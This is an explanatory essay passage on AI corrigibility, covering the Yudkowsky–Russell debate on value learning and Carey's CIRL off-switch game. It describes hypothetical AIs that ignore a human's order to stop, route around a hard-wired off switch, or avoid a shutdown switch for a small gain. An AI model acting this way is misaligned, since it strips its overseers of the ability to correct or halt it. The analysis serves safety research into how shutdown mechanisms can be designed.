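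An AI can learn from evidence that a hypothesis is true only if it starts by giving that hypothesis a probability above zero, however small. Suppose it gives the correct hypothesis about what Ann wants a probability of one in a million, and each objection from Ann is twice as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it is false. After 20 independent objections, the probability rises to about 51%. If it had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero however many times Ann objected.

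But an AI may fail to learn the right answer even if it gave that answer a probability above zero from the start. The problem that Mindermann and Armstrong described can cause this. If an AI thinks that Ann loves soup and is embarrassed to say so, it may stay confident of this however often she complains.

Yudkowsky also said that the AI can stop listening before it becomes certain. It stops when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth obtaining, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. It can predict that this will happen, so it has a reason to protect itself in advance. He expected that any rule we currently know how to write down would lead to an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything we care about.

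Russell thought Yudkowsky's side undervalued the step from writing down values to writing down a rule for learning them. Writing a correct square root algorithm, for example, is real progress towards finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he answered that an AI with the wrong rule wouldn't let us switch it off, while we would never need to switch off one with the right rule.

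They also disagreed about whether anyone can build such an AI. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to give a modern trained system a goal like "maximise whatever humans turn out to want". Russell answers that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with methods that designers can program more directly. Christiano, who has discussed the question with Russell, understands him to hope that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best current model of human values is always good enough for the AIs of the day. If so, the rule might never have to be right in the limit, but cognitive science would have to advance very fast.

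Russell's reply seems right about gaps in the AI's knowledge, which evidence can fill, but it is weaker against mistakes in how the AI interprets evidence. Designers can reduce the danger by inspecting what an AI has learned before they give it any power, but they would still want a way to stop it afterwards.

### When the mistake is in the AI's own goal

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a small programming error can defeat the off switch. In one of the paper's games, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky action's value. She recommends an action, and the AI decides whether to follow her advice.

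A sound AI takes the risky action when she recommends it and the safe one otherwise, and averages about 1.5. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the AI value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever she says, and averages −24. The overall average is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.05.

The faulty AI is uncertain about the hidden fact and learns about it from the human, as it should under the theory of assistance games. When she tells it to stop, it correctly concludes that the outcome will be the one worth −50 to her, but goes ahead because it thinks that outcome is worth 54. An off switch makes no difference if the AI can ignore it. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same kind of failure with only trivial changes to the game. *Human Control* (2023) adds that human instructions are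 therefore least useful when people need them most, to correct important errors.

Carey then considers an AI with a hard-wired off switch that always shuts it down when the human tells it to. The human can now get at least 0.9 on average, because she can stop the faulty AI before it does any damage. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

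Designers could reward the AI for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a sound AI will shut itself down and do nothing useful. A reward exactly equal to what the AI expects to lose by shutting down would instead make it indifferent to being switched off. In Carey's game, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off. If avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, for example because the AI can reuse the switch's parts, the AI avoids it.

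Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small, verified module, and not on a correct prior over everything people might value. Engineers can check a small module much more thoroughly than a theory of human preferences. They would still have to make sure that the AI couldn't bypass the module, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable.
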